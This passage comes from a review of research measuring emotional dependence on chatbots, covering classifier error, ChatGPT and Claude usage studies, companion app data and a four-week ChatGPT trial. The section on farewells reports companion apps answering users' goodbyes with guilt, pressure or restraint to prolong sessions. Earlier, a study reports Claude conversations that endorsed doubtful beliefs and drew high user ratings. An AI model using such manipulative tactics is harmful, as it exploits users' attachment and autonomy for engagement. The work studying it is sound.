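If the researcher knows the error rates, this is easy to put right. With *f* as the share of users flagged, *s* as the share of dependent users that the classifier catches and *e* as the share of other users that it wrongly flags, the true share is

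(*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

Here that is (0.00634 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005), or 0.15%, the correct rate. But the answer depends heavily on *e*. If the researcher assumes the classifier wrongly flags 0.6% of non-dependent users instead of 0.5%, the estimate from the same 6,343 flags drops to about 380 dependent users. At 0.4%, it rises to about 2,600. Telling 0.4% from 0.6% requires examining many thousands of users who are not dependent, far more than a small validation set includes.

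The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's estimate. If the 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, a classifier that wrongly flagged one person in 670 would produce it even if nobody was attached to ChatGPT. It is very unlikely that nobody is, given how many people describe such attachments themselves. But the estimate could be much too high or much too low, and the figure of "over a million people" is as uncertain as the percentage it is based on.

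Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, then in a given week it will wrongly flag about 0.5% of people who have five conversations and nearly 5% of people who have 50. Unless researchers allow for this, heavy users will look more dependent simply because the classifier has more chances to wrongly flag them.

### Affective conversations with Claude

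Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked for emotional use in about 4.5 million Claude conversations from two weeks in April 2025. The researchers removed conversations in which people wanted Claude to produce something, such as a blog post or a short story, and sorted the rest into categories. They counted 2.9% of all conversations as affective. Most of these were requests for coaching or for advice about relationships with other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%, partly because Claude is trained to discourage it.

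This study's definition of an affective conversation is broad. It includes asking Claude how to handle a touchy colleague, though the user may feel no attachment to Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a second classifier that looked for any conversation that was emotionally important to the user. The affective categories covered 86% of the conversations it found, and the rest included many questions about medical matters and what dreams mean. To check the sorting, three human raters labelled 100 conversations, and Claude's labels for the type of affective conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time.

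According to the same appendix, no affective category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few very active people did not drive the results. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that affective use is concentrated in a few people, because researchers who draw conversations at random from a huge pool will rarely draw the same person's twice, however often that person talks to Claude. Anthropic cautions that the figure doesn't mean very active users are absent.

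Anthropic also compared the tone of people's first three messages with that of their last three. Conversations involving coaching, counselling, companionship or advice ended slightly more positively than they began. People often open with the problem, which would account for some of the change. A better mood at the end also doesn't rule out dependence, because a person who has come to need comfort from a chatbot will presumably feel better after getting it. Anthropic did not analyse individual users over time and acknowledged that this made dependence hard to study.

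Longer conversations that people started for coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, which might be one way dependence begins.

### Attachment and reliance on Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for dependence more directly. They mainly studied *disempowerment*, which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. They rated attachment and reliance because they expected both to make disempowerment more likely, and found that it became more common as either increased.

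The study used 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest on each scale. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe attachment occurred in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. Each was moderate in roughly 1 in 450 to 500 conversations and mild in about 1 in 150.

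A severely attached user might say they no longer know who they are without the AI, and a severely reliant user might say they can't get through the day without it. The researchers had a language model group similar conversations and summarise each group, so they could see patterns without reading anyone's chats. Among attached users, Claude's most common role was substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also common. Some users kept "memory files" to bring the same partner back in the next conversation. The great majority of attached users were attached to Claude itself rather than to an invented character.

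Almost all reliant users consulted the AI very frequently. Some worried about message limits or losing a conversation, which is the closest a transcript comes to showing separation distress. About a quarter had no working support from other people, but most had some and a few had plenty, so people can be reliant without being isolated.

Much of this reliance was about decisions. One group of users asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. These users may need Claude desperately without seeking company or comfort from it, so the 1 in 2,500 figure is not a clean measure of emotional dependence. The attachment figure is not one either, because it includes people who are devoted to Claude but might manage without it.

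The ratings are only roughly accurate. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier could pass it while confusing mild reliance, where a person functions normally, with moderate reliance, where they struggle without the AI. The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. And severe reliance is so rare that wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,500 would make the measured rate twice the true rate.

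### How users rated these conversations

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential, whether Claude was endorsing doubtful beliefs, passing moral judgement on users' partners, or writing users' personal messages for them.

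Ratings were lower than average when a conversation contained signs that the person had acted and regretted it, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then feeling it "wasn't me". People who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

The published ratings are for disempowerment, with no separate result for attached or reliant users, who may also be pleased with their conversations. The results show that approval in the moment is a poor test of whether a conversation was good for someone. A developer who trains a model to earn more thumbs-up ratings could make disempowering conversations more common. When the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training, it neither strongly favoured disempowering replies nor reliably gave them lower scores.

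In the same rated conversations, disempowerment and the factors that go with it became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. The overall increase was gradual, however, and it also appeared within individual subjects such as relationships, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain it. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, people may have submitted fewer complaints about them, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and ratings that people choose to submit are a poor basis for measuring a trend.

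### Messages, conversations and people

OpenAI's 0.15% and Anthropic's 1 in 1,200 (0.08%) cannot be compared directly, because OpenAI's figure is a share of people and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. They therefore do not show that attachment is about twice as common on ChatGPT.

A hypothetical chatbot service has 1,000 users, who in one week have 10,000 conversations containing 100,000 messages. Two users show signs of attachment, each in five conversations, with four messages in each conversation showing those signs. The signs therefore appear in 0.2% of users, 0.1% of conversations and 0.04% of messages. The next week, with the same totals, only one user shows signs of attachment, but in 50 conversations. The share of users has halved to 0.1%, while the share of conversations has risen fivefold to 0.5%.

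There is no fixed ratio between these measures. To convert one to another, a researcher would need to know how many conversations attached users have, how long they are, and how many contain any sign of attachment. A share of conversations also gives more weight to frequent users, since someone who has 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to turn up in a random sample as someone who has one. Results also depend on the period measured, because more people will show a sign of attachment at least once in a month than in a week.

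| What the classifier looked for | Unit | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a week | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| The same | Messages | 0.03% | OpenAI |
| Advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay | Conversations | 2.9% | Anthropic |
| Companionship or roleplay | Conversations | Under 0.5% | Anthropic |
| Severe attachment to Claude | Conversations | 0.08% | Sharma and colleagues |
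| Severe reliance on Claude | Conversations | 0.04% | Sharma and colleagues |

Definitions can change a figure just as much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In around 6% of these, people asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives. That is about double the 2.9% figure from a year earlier, but it doesn't show that emotional use of Claude had doubled, because the new category includes questions about careers, health and money, and the filtering reduced the weight of frequent users.

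Some of these obstacles are avoidable. Phang et al. and Sharma et al. have both published their prompts, so another company could run the same tests on its own logs and report results in the same units. It would still need to check the prompts on each product, because people may express attachment differently when talking to a voice than when typing.

### What the transcript leaves out

Emotional dependence includes distress when the chatbot is unavailable, but logs only record conversations with it. When ChatGPT was down one Sunday, Colin paced about waiting for it, and OpenAI would learn of his anxiety only if he mentioned it afterwards, which many people wouldn't. A classifier may also miss someone who depends on a nightly chat about television, because nothing they type suggests dependence, and it may wrongly flag someone who types "I'd die without you" in thanks for help with a tax form.

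Logs also give little evidence of what the chatbot has replaced. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The remaining 78% may have had none, or may have had no reason to mention them. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked if Claude had not been available. That matters because someone who talks to Claude at seven in the evening may have stopped calling her sister, while someone who talks to it at three in the morning, when everyone she knows is asleep, isn't giving up a conversation with anyone else.

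Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation without seeing the person's others, so they could not tell whether a crisis had passed by the following week. Even a company that follows accounts over time sees only what people do on its own product. A heavy user who stops using it may have recovered, gone on holiday or moved to a companion app. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by linking transcripts to surveys, as Phang and colleagues did for about 400 people, but only for users who agree to answer.

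## Usage data from companion apps

Dependence is probably more common among users of companion apps than among users of general-purpose assistants, but it is harder to study there. Most of the public evidence about these apps comes from company announcements, lawsuits and users who volunteered for research.

### Users and hours

The newest figures for Character.AI, where people chat with characters that other users have created, come from its bankruptcy case, which it filed on 12 October 2026. In a sworn declaration the next day, its chief executive said the app had a monthly audience of about 12 million people and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Another filing in the case lists about 163 million current and past users.

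A sworn statement is better evidence than a press release, but this wording does not make clear which users the average covers. If a quarter of the 12 million monthly users open the app on a given day, and the 120 minutes applies only to them, the average across all monthly users is 30 minutes a day. The company was also looking for a buyer, which gave it a reason to make its users sound keen.

The Kentucky Attorney General's January complaint (2026) gives an earlier, higher count of over 20 million monthly Character.AI users. The drop to 12 million may be real, since the company had promised to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats by 25 November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). But Rijo points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether its figures date from before or after that change. The Kentucky complaint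 also puts the website's monthly visitors at over 180 million people, but that figure probably counts visits, since it is higher than the total number of past and current users in the bankruptcy filing.

Figures for Replika differ even more. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) cites the company's total of over 30 million registered users, which includes anyone who ever signed up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) gives 2.5 million, which is apparently the number of active users.

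| App | Users | Date of figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | About 12 million a month | October 2026 | Sworn declaration, reported by Rijo |
| Character.AI | About 163 million, current and past | October 2026 | Bankruptcy filing, reported by Rijo |
| Character.AI | Over 20 million a month | January 2026 | Kentucky's complaint |
| Character.AI | 28 million active | Undated, published 2026 | De Freitas |
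| Character.AI | Over 20 million | March 2024 | Company figure, cited by Liu and colleagues |
| Replika | 2.5 million | Undated, published 2026 | De Freitas |
| Replika | Over 30 million registered | August 2024 | Company figure, cited by Liu and colleagues |
| Chai | 4 million | Undated, published 2026 | De Freitas |
| XiaoIce | Over 660 million | Undated, published 2026 | De Freitas |

Surveys suggest that most people's sessions are fairly short. Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. About 43% said a typical session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and 35% said it was shorter. About 1%, or roughly five people, reported sessions of more than four hours. Someone with 15- to 30-minute sessions would need four to eight of them a day to reach Character.AI's average of two hours a day. Some people may do that, but it seems more likely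 that a few very heavy users raise the average.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found a similar spread in survey answers from 467 people who talk to AI socially, three-quarters of them with general-purpose assistants. Respondents averaged about 5.5 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 7.5 hours. Because hours can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average almost certainly means that most people were below the average and a few were far above it. Character.AI would have to publish the whole distribution of its users' hours to show how many are heavy users.

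### Coming back and staying on

App companies closely track *retention*, the share of new users who are still using the app after a set time, and *session length*, how long users stay on each visit. The user totals allow only a crude guess at retention. Character.AI's 12 million monthly users are about 7% of its 163 million current and past users, and Replika's 2.5 million are about 8% of its registered total. These percentages aren't true retention rates, because they mix people who joined last week with people who joined years ago, and one person may have several accounts. But they suggest that most people who try these apps stop using them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) likewise describes the industry as having long sessions but losing many users in the long run.

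Surveys of current users can make people seem to stay longer than they do, because they leave out those who quit. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), half of the 1,131 Character.AI users had been on the platform for more than a year, but the researchers accepted only current users who had been on it for over a month.

Retention and session length, like total hours of use, don't distinguish enjoyment from need. Nadia, the novel-writing nurse, might have two-hour sessions every Sunday for a year because she enjoys them, while a man who can't sleep until his Replika says good night might use the app for only ten minutes a night. Both would count as retained users. Session length can also include time when the user isn't chatting. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked.

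Liu and colleagues found that problematic-use scores correlated with session length at 0.30 and with frequency of use at 0.34, so each measure of use shares only about a tenth of its variation with problematic use.

### What apps say to a user who is leaving

Session length also depends on how the chatbot responds when someone tries to leave. Many people say goodbye before closing the app, which gives the chatbot an opportunity to try to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

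To see how apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers audited six popular ones: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, which sold no advertising or paid extras, gave none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. No real users were leaving, although the abstract calls these "real farewells", so the audit shows only how the apps reply to someone new, not to someone who has confided in them for a year.

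Some of the replies De Freitas and colleagues counted are mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a host might say to a departing guest. Others are harder to excuse, such as a character seizing the user's arm, although some characters on role-play apps may be domineering by design. The researchers leave open whether such replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Flourish produced none of them, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

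The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and send a farewell. Jessie's reply was randomly assigned to be a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table combines results from the audit and the experiment. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

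| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Example from the experiment | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting it is too soon to go | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Implying the chatbot will suffer | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
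| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraining the user | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | | |
| Neutral goodbye | | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. The baseline was very low, with about one message sent for every four participants who got a neutral goodbye. Even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half of use. Still, an app that did this to millions of people every day would gain a lot of total usage time.

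Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying just to be polite. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared a neutral goodbye with a hint that there was more to say. The hint made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. After a long chat, for example, expected enjoyment was 57 out of 100 with the hint and 58 without. The hint worked about as well after five minutes as after 15, so it didn't require much of a bond.

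This experiment is the best evidence that sessions can get longer without becoming more enjoyable. It doesn't show that people stayed because they needed the companion, since the participants were paid and had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. De Freitas argues that people attached to a companion would find such appeals harder to resist, because leaving would mean giving up a comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. This is plausible, but in the experiment Jessie's claims to need the user were the least effective tactic, and guilt did not explain why participants stayed. Researchers would have to test the idea on people who are already attached to a companion.

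Some tactics that lengthen sessions could also drive users away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye, 70 when the chatbot said it needed the user and 74 when it tried to restrain them. When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, the tactic that had kept people longest, the average was 43. A company looking only at its usage numbers would have little reason to drop that tactic. Character.AI now earns nearly half its revenue from advertising, according to Rijo, so longer sessions make it money.

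### Character.AI users who shared their chats

Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly at Stanford, studied the well-being of people who use Character.AI for company. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, they recruited 1,131 adults in the United States who were native English speakers and had talked to at least three characters. All of them completed a survey, and 237 also donated chat histories for an extra $20. These histories contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about 100 messages a session.

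The researchers identified companionship in three ways, with very different results. When people had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "partner", as judged by GPT-4o. Among people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the models classed as companionship.

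People may be reluctant to tick a box marked companionship, but some measures are also easier to meet than others. One affectionate scene among 20 conversations is enough to meet the last measure. Romantic role-play appeared in 68% of donated sessions, but users can write a romantic scene without feeling love for the character. The study also reports that only 47.8% of people who had not named companionship as their main use had a companionship conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the 92.9%. Both figures could be true only if most donors had named companionship as their main use, which seems unlikely when so few people in the full sample did.

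All three measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being, which the researchers scored from six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. The gap was widest for people who named companionship as their main use, with a coefficient of −0.48 after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and how intensively they used chatbots. Being single had a similar coefficient, −0.47, in the same analysis.

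More intensive use, by contrast, was associated with higher well-being overall. The intensity scale covers time spent and number of chatbots, but also emotional connection and how far chatbots fit into daily life, so it partly measures how much people like them. Among people who did not mainly want companionship, well-being rose with intensity (a coefficient of 0.30). Among those who did, the coefficient was 0.31 lower, or about zero. The companionship users who used Character.AI most intensively were therefore no worse off than those who used it less. The gap between the groups widened with intensity because well-being rose only among the other users.

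Self-disclosure, or willingness to tell a chatbot personal things, shows a more worrying pattern. Among people who came for other reasons, those who disclosed more had slightly higher well-being (0.08). Among companionship users, those who disclosed more had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30). This result depends on about 133 people and on the forced-choice question. When the researchers used people's own descriptions to identify companionship users, the difference was small and could have been chance. The corresponding model for donated chats did not produce a usable result.

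The donated chats suggest one reason for the link. Of the conversations with a lot of self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with that history may well have been unhappy before downloading the app. Disclosure might also do harm, if the chatbot responds badly or people stop confiding in anyone else. A single survey can't show which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, which is a better way to establish the order.

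### Small offline networks

Zhang and colleagues also asked people how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more likely to name companionship as their main use and more willing to disclose personal things, but they did not use chatbots more intensively overall. The difference in companionship use was small. The coefficient implies about three percentage points for a two-point gap on the network scale, which runs from 2 to 12.

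The researchers found no sign that chatbots make up for missing friends. If they did, companionship should look less harmful, or even helpful, among people with few friends. The data were about 6.5 times more consistent with a model in which companionship had the same association with well-being whatever the size of someone's network.

Network size mattered far more than companionship. In a model that included network size, the companionship coefficient was only −0.22, and its margin of error narrowly excluded zero. That model leaves out intensity, so the two companionship coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but some of the apparent effect of companionship probably comes from having few people to talk to.

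The benefit of a large network was also weaker among intensive users, which the researchers take as a sign that heavy chatbot use may undercut the value of friends. The statistics fit another reading equally well, that chatbots help people with few friends. The coefficient linking intensity to well-being is about 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and about 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above, so intensive use went with a larger advantage among people with smaller networks.

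### Less lonely, but high on problematic use

Averages like these can hide differences between users. Liu and colleagues therefore had a computer sort their 404 participants into groups with similar answers about their chatbot use, personality and social lives, and settled on seven groups.

| Type of user | Share | Loneliness | Chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Low | Average |
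| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | Below average | High, with the longest sessions |
| Lonely light | 15% | High | Average |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | High | Average |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Low | Average to low |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | High | Average frequency, short sessions |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Average | Very low |

The "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users had the highest problematic-use scores, with no significant difference between the two groups. Yet the fulfilled dependents had adequate social lives and said that chatbots had improved their interactions with people, while the lonely moderates socialised little and preferred chatbots to humans. Across the whole sample, problematic use was associated with more loneliness. The fulfilled dependents, about 74 people, are a large exception to this pattern.

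These users may need the chatbot but be content as long as they have it, in which case problems would appear only if they lost access. They may instead be enthusiasts, like Nadia, whose absorption raises their scores. Or they may be at an early stage, before they have lost any friends because of the chatbot. The researchers label people "dependent" if they have strong emotional engagement and high problematic-use scores, but the label does not establish that they would be distressed without the chatbot.

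The seven types are rough. Their silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups are separated, was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, where clearly separate groups score well above zero. The average participant was therefore about as close to another group as to their own. Liu and colleagues also found that the groups differed in loneliness and problematic use, but they had used participants' answers about both to form the groups. The types are best understood as descriptions of common combinations, and another sample might divide differently.

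Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users by how they related to the AI, without considering loneliness, and found five profiles, ranging from people who treated it as a tool to people who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for by the AI, but the profiles were only weakly related to loneliness. This supports the more general point in Liu and colleagues' results that attachment to a chatbot is a poor indicator of loneliness.

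### Records that only the companies have

Volunteers for these studies were mostly American adults on paid survey sites. People who are ashamed of their use, or too unwell to fill in forms, may not sign up. Those who donated chats to Zhang and colleagues also had to install a browser extension and chose which chats to share. None of these surveys included teenagers, although De Freitas cites a 2025 survey in which nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

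Researchers without access to company logs have had to find other sources. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm. The documents can show how an attachment developed over months, but they can't show how common harm is, because people whose attachments turned out well rarely end up in court.

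Character.AI could answer some of these questions from its own records. It could publish how time on the app is distributed and how many of the heaviest users in one month are still among the heaviest a year later. With users' consent, it could also survey people who tried to cut down and compare those who succeeded with those who came back within days. There may be little time to do this, because the platform will close if no buyer keeps it running, according to the company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Users can still download their chats, so researchers could ask volunteers for complete histories now and follow up with them if the app shuts down.

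## The four-week ChatGPT trial

People who use a companion app have chosen to, so surveys of them can't show how they would have fared with a different chatbot. A randomized trial partly solves this problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT over 28 days. The team published its results in March 2025 and revised them that October, and the two versions report different effects of voice and topic. The trial is better known for the claim that heavy use of ChatGPT makes people lonely, but neither version establishes this.

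### Nine groups and five minutes a day

The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral ChatGPT voice, or with a more expressive, engaging one. They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics (such as falling out with a brother), non-personal topics (such as how suspension bridges stay up), or either. The nine resulting groups had an average of 109 people each by the end of the trial.

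Combining the two factors lets the researchers use everyone's data twice. They test the effect of voice by comparing about 327 people who typed with about 327 who heard each voice, since each group has the same mix of topics. They then regroup the same people by topic to test the effect of topic.

The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, with individual averages ranging from about 1 minute to about 28. Active Character.AI users average two hours a day, so they would reach the average participant's four-week total in a day and a quarter.

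Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Early in the trial, average scores for dependence and problematic use were near the bottom of their scales.

### The March and October results

| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice | No significant effect |
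| Topic | Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones; non-personal topics went with more dependence among heavy users | No significant effect |
| Time spent | More time went with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socializing | More time went with consistently worse outcomes |
| Characteristics of the user | Attachment tendencies went with loneliness, and trust in the chatbot with dependence | Trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it went with dependence and problematic use |

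In their October abstract, Fang and colleagues report that both participants and the chatbot behaved differently depending on the assigned condition. For example, MIT Media Lab's earlier summary of the research says that people who typed showed more signs of emotion per message than people who spoke. These differences did not lead to detectable differences in how people were doing at the end of the trial.

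The abstract does not explain why the earlier effects disappeared. One possible reason is the number of comparisons. The March version compared two voices with text and two kinds of topic with open-ended conversation, and looked at how each of these four differences changed with time spent. That makes eight comparisons for each outcome, or 32 for all four. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be

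1 − 0.95^32,

or about 81%. The outcomes overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but a few chance findings would not be surprising. A stricter threshold would remove most of them.

The March results on conversation topic were also mixed. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary published that May, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues point out that socializing fell less in the non-personal groups than in the others. On the other three outcomes, people in the non-personal groups appeared to do slightly worse than people in the personal groups, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. Even the first version therefore contained little evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot are harmful.

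The March findings are still being cited. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, which covers a different trial from 2026, quotes the original abstract.

### How small an effect the trial could detect

This trial was probably large enough to detect anything but a small effect on loneliness, which matters because a finding of "no significant effect" means little if a trial is too small to detect one. Ophir and colleagues cite a coefficient of 0.877 for starting loneliness, meaning that a person who began one point lonelier than someone otherwise similar tended to finish 0.877 points lonelier on the same scale. If scores were about equally spread out at the start and the end, the coefficient is close to a correlation, and starting loneliness accounts for roughly 77% of the variation in final loneliness.

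Once researchers adjust for that, only 23% of the variation is left to obscure an effect. The standard error for comparing text with one of the voices, in standard deviations of loneliness, is then about

√(0.23 × 2/327) = 0.038.

The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.7 on the four-point loneliness scale, that is 0.07 of a point. The trial would therefore probably have detected an effect if using a voice for about five minutes a day had made people much lonelier or much less lonely within four weeks. It provides much less evidence about the effects of using one for an hour a day.

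Effects in the March version were also small. Ophir and colleagues note that the strongest effect involving topic, on socializing, had a coefficient of 0.05, which they treat as a correlation of about 0.05. That conversion works only if the coefficient is in standard deviations. If it is in points on the socializing scale, which averages six questions scored from 0 to 5, the effect is equivalent to three people in ten moving up one step on one question. Either effect would be small. But if the coefficient meant 0.05 points for every extra minute a day, ten more minutes would correspond to half a point, which is a large effect. The smaller readings seem more plausible, since an effect that large would probably have remained after the revision.

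### Why some people talked for longer

Fortune (2025) accurately reported that frequent, sustained use of ChatGPT "may be linked" to loneliness. Readers could easily infer more than a link from the title of MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, but the article explains that lonely people may simply be more likely to seek out the chatbot.

Participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, so something else could have made them talk more and also feel lonelier. If Colin's custody hearing had gone badly during the trial, he might have talked to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night and finished lonelier, even if ChatGPT had no effect on him.

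Free time could produce the same pattern, since people with empty evenings have more time to spend on a chatbot. Loneliness may also lead directly to chatbot use. PsyPost describes a survey in which people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and greater use was followed by more isolation. The influence may therefore run both ways, and a link between time spent and loneliness at the end of the trial can't separate the two directions.

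The direction of causation is even harder to establish for dependence. A person who feels a need for ChatGPT will spend more time with it, so long use is partly a symptom of dependence. Trust in the chatbot might make people dependent, or people who depend on it might have persuaded themselves that it is trustworthy.

### How self-selection can imitate an effect of voice

Participants chose how long they used ChatGPT, which also makes it hard to interpret the March claim that voice was better than text for people who talked briefly but lost its advantage among people who talked for longer. Random assignment makes the voice and text groups comparable overall, but it does not make heavy voice users comparable with heavy text users, because being assigned to voice may change who becomes a heavy user.

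In the made-up example below, 20 people in each group of 100 have a bad month for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT and end it lonelier. They find speaking more appealing than typing, so more of them become heavy users in the voice group than in the text group.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 people, 20 having a bad month (20%) | 100 people, 20 having a bad month (20%) |
| Light users | 80 people, 10 having a bad month (12.5%) | 76 people, 2 having a bad month (2.6%) |
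| Heavy users | 20 people, 10 having a bad month (50%) | 24 people, 18 having a bad month (75%) |

In this example, voice has no effect on loneliness, as the first row shows, yet it appears to protect light users from loneliness and to cause it in heavy users. Questionnaires given at the start would not reveal the problem if the bad month began later. The trial's own data may not have worked like this, but only the comparison of whole groups is protected by random assignment, and in October that comparison showed no significant effect.

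### Adjusting for loneliness at the start

Ophir and colleagues make the same basic objection about time, and also argue that the researchers should have analysed the change in each person's score instead of the final score. In their example, a man called Jonny starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, and improves to 22. He still ends up lonelier than most people, so they worry that the analysis would associate his heavy use with loneliness and miss his improvement.

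This overstates the problem, because the researchers adjusted for starting scores. Their analysis is roughly

final = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × start,

where *b* is the link between time and final loneliness among people who started out equally lonely. Subtracting the starting score from both sides gives

final − start = *a* + *b* × time + (*c* − 1) × start.

Analysing change while still adjusting for the starting score would leave *b*, the link with time, the same. If the average participant scored 18 at both the start and the end, a coefficient of 0.877 predicts a final score of about 30 for someone who began at 32. Jonny's score of 22 was lower than that, so his heavy use would push *b* towards showing a benefit.

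Dropping the adjustment and looking only at change would create a new bias. People with extreme starting scores tend to move back towards the average, so people who started out lonely would improve more than others whatever they did. If they also chatted more, ChatGPT would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

A smaller version of the objection does hold up. A questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and someone may fill it in after an unusually good lunch. If truly lonelier people chat more, then among people with the same starting score, the heavy users will more often be those whose score was too low that day. Their later scores will tend to be higher, as if chatting had made them lonelier. If nobody's true loneliness changes, this false link is about

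*q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*²)

in standard deviations, where *q* is the correlation between time and the questionnaire score and *r* is the correlation between the first and last scores. With *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.88, it comes to about 0.012. So imperfect measurement could account for a very weak link but not a strong one. Events during the month, such as Colin's hearing, are a more serious difficulty because no adjustment for starting scores can remove them.

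### No group without ChatGPT

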